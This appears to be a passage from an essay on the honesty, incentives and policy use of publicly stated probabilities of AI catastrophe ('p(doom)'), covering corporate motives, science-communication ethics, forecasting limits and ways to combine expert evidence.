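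A customer who hears that a system might overpower humanity is unlikely to doubt that it can do routine work such as processing invoices. Regulation can also favour large companies. If safety tests cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in sales spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. A company could benefit without anyone lying, by hiring people who are sincerely frightened and letting them talk, because their fear makes its products look impressive. Jacob Coxon says his former colleagues' fears are genuine, but that is consistent with this version of the argument.

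But critics need to show that talk of extinction has these effects. *Examining Popular Arguments* suggests that executives are prominent mainly because they were already rich and powerful, and that warnings about extinction strengthen the case for regulation now. Critics also accuse companies of using the warnings both to avoid regulation and to obtain it. Both accusations may be true of different companies, but critics should say which company wants which rule.

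Warnings can also cost a company money. Suppose a frightening statement adds 2%, or $40 billion, to the value of a $2 trillion company, and a ban on its most advanced products would halve that value. The company then loses money on average if the statement raises the chance of a ban by more than four percentage points. This cost is plausible, since Axios reports that people outside the industry increasingly hear these numbers as a safety alarm.

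The legal risk is harder to judge. If an AI system kills people, a public statement that its developers expected the danger could help the victims' lawyers. But a company about to sell shares has reason to tell investors about serious risks, because they may sue if it hides them. Staff can also leave whether a company acknowledges the danger or denies it. Coxon resigned from a company that talks openly about the danger, and a company that denied it might lose worried employees even faster.

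The warnings are also older than the companies, though a company can still make use of an old fear. Even *Humanity in the Age of AI*, which is critical of them, traces the warnings to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965.

Marketing seems a poor explanation of why researchers first became worried, but a better one of why a company might let them say so publicly. Critics could test the marketing explanation by checking whether a company's stated risk increases before it seeks funding, whether it gives customers and regulators different numbers for the same event, and whether it supports rules that would restrict its own largest models.

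### Discounting for self-interest

Someone who benefits from stating a high p(doom) may still be saying exactly what she believes, and her estimate may even be too low. Similarly, a surgeon earns more if she recommends an operation, but some of her patients do need surgery. Her motive is a reason to get a second opinion, not to conclude that the patient is healthy.

An invented example shows how much a listener should discount a statement that serves the speaker's interests. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 30% chance that an executive privately puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%, and that 60% of executives who hold this view say so publicly. If saying so would hurt their companies, perhaps only 5% of executives who don't hold the view would claim to. Hearing the warning should then raise the listener's estimate of the chance that the executive believes it from 30% to 84%. If saying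 so would help their companies, perhaps 40% of those who don't hold the view would claim to, and the listener's estimate should rise only to 39%.

Even a self-serving warning from an executive is weak evidence that the executive believes it. It would be evidence against sincerity only if executives who don't believe such warnings were more likely to give them than those who do. A listener should therefore give a self-serving statement little weight rather than assume the opposite. The same applies when an investor who opposes regulation says the risk is negligible.

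Listeners often struggle to tell which statements are against a speaker's interest. Evan Hubinger's 10% could have helped Anthropic by making its technology look powerful, or hurt it by frightening the public. If both seem equally likely, the listener in the example should raise her estimate only to about 53%. A high number that alarms shareholders may also please colleagues. Speakers who know that people trust admissions against interest have a reason to make some.

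All these percentages measure only how confident the listener is that the executive is sincere. To judge the danger itself, she needs his reasons, which she can examine without knowing his motive for giving them.

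## Honesty norms for people who publish catastrophe probabilities

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the conflict between honesty and public influence in 1989, long before people began asking for a p(doom). He told *Discover* magazine that scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. He said they therefore "have to offer up scary scenarios", make simplified and dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant "being both".

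Critics often left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further, claiming in a newsletter for American physicists that Schneider had advised scientists to consider "stretching the truth". Schneider had never given that advice.

Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites and that he disapproved of exaggeration. He wanted scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up their short statements with articles and books that include the caveats. He also urged them to say which of their probabilities are subjective and what each one is based on. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't cover the case where a scientist can't be both honest and effective.

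### Saying it bluntly

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour say that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever your intention. They criticize people in AI safety who privately think all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly support milder measures because they consider a halt politically impossible.

Leahy and Alfour say that people who hide their views harm everyone who speaks openly. The two have often been told that their views are in the minority in the AI safety community, and they blame colleagues who agree with them in private. If everyone who wants a halt waits until it is respectable to say so, it may never become respectable. Leahy and Alfour accept that honest people will lose influence at first. They would tell the truth even if doing so seemed to increase the chance of doom, partly because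 they think lies have more unintended consequences than liars expect.

One reader replied that most people don't use the word "lie" this way. Somebody who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and she is dishonest only if she misrepresents her preference. Alfour's follow-up, *On lies and liars*, complains about similar replies. One person argued that witnesses swear to tell the whole truth as well as the truth, which would be unnecessary if omissions were already lies. This is a fair point about the word, but courts ask for the whole truth because omissions can mislead a jury just as badly as lies.

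The minimum-wage argument works better for policies than for probabilities. A researcher with a credence of 40% can campaign for safety tests without mentioning that number. But if somebody asks for her p(doom) and she says 10%, she is lying. She could honestly decline to give a number. An answer such as "experts disagree" is harder to judge, because it is true but lets the audience think that she is undecided.

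In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares makes the more practical argument that people who sound ashamed of their fears teach listeners to dismiss those fears, and that timid proposals look suspicious. Some of his friends helped draft SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. One of them concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too mild, because people who really expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than annual reports. He admits that the bill's failure fits both views.

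Soares finds better evidence in the advance praise for his book. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment, and few of the famous people they emailed without prior contact replied. Soares was also promoting the book when he wrote this. His results suggest that a blunt warning can win over some influential people, but he had no milder version of the book to compare it with.

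### Choosing words for their effect

Isaac King, who wants people to stop using the term "p(doom)", thinks that anyone who is fully honest about everything will become an outcast. In his view, most people find both explicit probabilities and extinction from AI strange, and may reject both if they hear about them together. He would tell a general audience that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology", and save probabilities for people who are used to them.

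This needn't be dishonest, since the speaker may only be stating her belief in ordinary language. But "gambling with our lives" is as vague as Christiano's "meaningful risk", so she should be willing to give her number to anyone who asks.

Nobody can avoid choosing words partly for their effect. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* observes that even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good. A rule against false statements would not stop a campaigner or a lobbyist from truthfully quoting whichever survey result suits them.

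People who adjust their probabilities to influence an audience also need to predict how it will react. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* argues that this is a prediction about a complex system and should meet the same standards as other such predictions. A researcher who halves her p(doom) to sound reasonable is relying on a forecast about public opinion that she has probably never tested. If the forecast is wrong, she has misled people without gaining anything from it.

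### Whether scientists have to be sincere

The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor (2023) explains his reasoning and opposes it in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*. John starts from the fact that people often learn science from institutions such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. On his account, people infer that the institution makes a claim because the claim meets scientific standards, and then accept it because they trust those standards.

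Whether someone can properly announce a conclusion in an official or professional role doesn't depend on whether they privately believe it. A spokesperson can properly announce a panel's conclusion even if she disagrees with it. A scientist shouldn't announce a conclusion as a scientist if her belief rests on evidence her peers haven't reviewed, however sincere she is.

John even defends some inaccuracy. In his example, a shepherd sees one wolf but shouts that a pack is attacking, because the townsfolk wouldn't come for a single wolf. The shepherd's false statement gives them the true belief that the sheep are in danger.

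*Scientific deceit* (John 2018) proposes a rule against "wishful speaking" instead of a rule requiring sincerity. Wishful speaking means making a claim that doesn't meet the relevant scientific standards in order to get the benefits of people believing it. For example, an epidemiologist might call a vaccine safe without enough evidence because she wants parents to keep vaccinating their children.

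Sincerity is not enough for someone who presents her p(doom) as a scientific result. No scientific community has agreed standards for estimating the probability of extinction. A professor who says "science puts the risk at 10%" to win support for a treaty is speaking wishfully, even if she believes the number. She can avoid this by calling the number her own judgement, but then her sincerity matters again because listeners have no institution's standards to rely on.

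The example of the shepherd and the wolf is also a poor guide to p(doom), because the shepherd knows that there is a wolf, while a campaigner who says 50% when she thinks 10% may be wrong about the danger altogether. Figdor objects more generally that the shepherd treats the townsfolk's beliefs as a mere means to an end, which is the same fault John finds in wishful speaking. Moore (2018) compares John's position to that of doctors in a 1961 survey, 90% of whom said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. The doctors' reasons included an unsubstantiated fear that patients would kill themselves.

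It isn't clear that openness reduces public trust in scientists. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness increases trust when the news is good and reduces it when the news is bad. But it proposes teaching people that science is fallible, so that scientists don't need to lie. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) state a more encouraging conclusion in their title, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

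### Whether "10%" can be a lie

A lie has to contradict something the speaker believes, and many people who state a p(doom) have no precise credence.

A researcher who thinks anything from 1% to 30% is reasonable is lying if she says 60%. She can honestly say 10% if it seems a fair summary, though she may sound more certain than she is. The case is harder if she tells a minister 30% and investors 1%. Each audience will assume it has heard her best estimate, so she has deceived at least one of them even though both numbers are within her range. A simple test is whether she would give the same number to an audience she wanted to push the other way.

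A careful speaker can have two honest answers to how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose she thinks three accounts of the future are equally likely to be right, and they put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 30%. The average is about 10%, but the median is 1%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that scoring rules reward the average, although the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". The average is more useful for decisions, because a one-in-three chance that the risk is 30% matters a great deal. But someone who hears only "10%" can't tell that she thinks the 30% account is probably wrong.

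A sincere number can also mislead because people are used to percentages that are based on data. When a doctor says a drug has a 10% chance of causing nausea, she normally means that about a tenth of the patients in a trial felt sick. Listeners may assume that a 10% chance of extinction also comes from counting cases. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most probabilities come from some grounded method, so people tend to trust a risk more when it has a number attached.

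A speaker who expects this mistake and does nothing to prevent it misleads her audience, even if her credence is exactly 10%. She could say that her number is "a judgement, not a measurement". Given Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, this should hurt her credibility less than saying "I'm not sure", because it describes the number rather than the speaker.

### Numbers as a basis for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. They argue that a government that restricts what people can do owes them reasons, and that a probability alone isn't a reason. If two computer scientists put the probability of an alien landing at 80%, people wouldn't prepare for one just because of that estimate.

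A forecaster might justify her probability of extinction from AI with past events, a theory or her own judgement. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can use physics and the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if her past forecasts had been accurate.

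Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecasting record could be good enough. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

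This figure depends on the mix of questions. If both forecasters considered only events with a true probability of one in a million, the second forecaster would expect five out of 500 to happen, and almost certainly none would. Researchers could therefore find out whether someone exaggerates small risks. But a person who judges rare accidents well may still be bad at judging AI, so the main objection still holds.

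Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

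A government that refuses to name a probability of extinction still has to make decisions that depend on one. Suppose a safety measure would cost $50 billion and reduce the probability of extinction by a tenth of its current value, and the government values preventing extinction at $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the current probability is above 0.5%. If the government rejects the measure as too expensive, it is acting as if the probability were lower than that. To decide, it only needs to judge which side of 0.5% is more plausible. Even that is hard, because the XPT experts' median estimate is 3% and the superforecasters' is 0.38%.

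The government also has to guess how much the measure would help, and a p(doom) doesn't include that estimate. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability alone can't justify a policy, but the decision still requires some estimate, and it is better if people can see and criticise it. They don't object to forecasts published with a clear explanation of the process and evidence behind them.

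### Asking for evidence as well as a probability

Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These two answers needn't add up to 100%, and the remainder represents ignorance.

For example, suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt with a strength of 80%. The other 20% is missing information rather than evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right person.

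Lohn defines a claim's "Belief" as the strength of the evidence for it, and its "Plausibility" as 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose an expert puts the evidence for a catastrophe at 5% and the evidence against it at 45%, leaving 50% for ignorance. The catastrophe then has a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 55%. Lohn calculates its probability by dividing the evidence for it by the total evidence for and against it, which gives 5/50, or 10%.

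The extra answers can show what people disagree about. In one of Lohn's examples, sceptics give a probability of 0.1% and a worried group gives 25%, although both put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.05%. They differ because the sceptics put the evidence against it at almost 50%, while the worried group puts it at 0.15%. The two groups should focus their discussion on the reasons to expect survival.

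Combining experts' probabilities is harder. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe 15% and another gives it 20%. If each number measures the expert's evidence for catastrophe and the remainder is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each expert adds evidence that the other lacks. If the remainder is evidence for survival, multiplying their answers gives 3% agreement on catastrophe, 68% agreement on survival and 29% contradiction. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which makes both 4.2%.

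Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI researchers have mostly read the same arguments. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts share evidence. This method is closer to averaging, and it gives about 17% if neither expert admits any ignorance.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules these methods use to combine evidence can produce paradoxical results, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. His formula for probability also ignores how much ignorance an expert reports. If the expert who put the evidence for catastrophe at 5% had split her 50% ignorance evenly between catastrophe and survival, her probability would have been 30% instead of 10%.

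The new numbers can't be scored against outcomes either, so people can skew them just as easily. A campaigner could announce that catastrophe is "55% plausible" and let listeners mistake that for a probability. The two questions are still worth asking, mainly because an expert who has to say how strong her evidence is will find it harder to hide that she has very little.

### Rewriting "my p(doom) is 10%"

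A researcher who wanted to avoid most of these misunderstandings could replace "my p(doom) is 10%" with something like this:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2050, if companies keep building more capable systems under roughly today's laws. Anything from 2% to 25% seems reasonable to me. This is a judgement that rests mainly on my view that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people. I would say 20% based on my own reasoning alone, but I have lowered it because colleagues I respect are less worried. I work for an AI company and own shares in it.

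| Addition | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Confusion between extinction and a takeover or smaller disaster | Leaves out other outcomes she may fear as much |
| Date | Confusion about the time span, and quiet postponement later | Hides any danger after 2050 |
| Conditions | Confusion between the risk with and without new laws | Listeners may miss the "if" |
| Range | False precision | People can quote whichever end they like |
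| Basis | The impression that somebody measured the risk | One reason has to stand for a longer argument |
| Deference to others | Counting her colleagues' opinions twice | Adds a second estimate to confuse with the first |
| Interests | A hidden motive | Listeners may not know which way to adjust |

The date should be a calendar year, which is harder to misquote than Hubinger's "within the next decade".

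Reporters can easily drop the condition from a conditional probability. If a forecaster estimates the chance of catastrophe assuming governments don't intervene, but she expects them to, leaving out that assumption makes her sound more pessimistic than she is.

The range may be the addition with the greatest drawbacks. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites research suggesting that giving a health risk as a range can reduce understanding, make the risk seem greater and lower the speaker's credibility, although it describes the evidence as conflicting. Listeners may also mistake the researcher's range for a calculated margin of error, when she means that she wouldn't call anyone whose estimate falls within it unreasonable.

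The full statement takes more than half a minute to say, which is too long for most interviews. She could instead say, "My guess is that there's about a 10% chance AI kills everyone by 2050 if we carry on as we are." This keeps the event, the date and the condition, and the word "guess" makes clear that nobody measured the risk. She can put the range, her reasons and the effect of her colleagues' opinions on a web page, as Schneider advised scientists to do with their caveats. She should still mention her shares in the interview, because a listener who doesn't know about them has no reason to look for the page.
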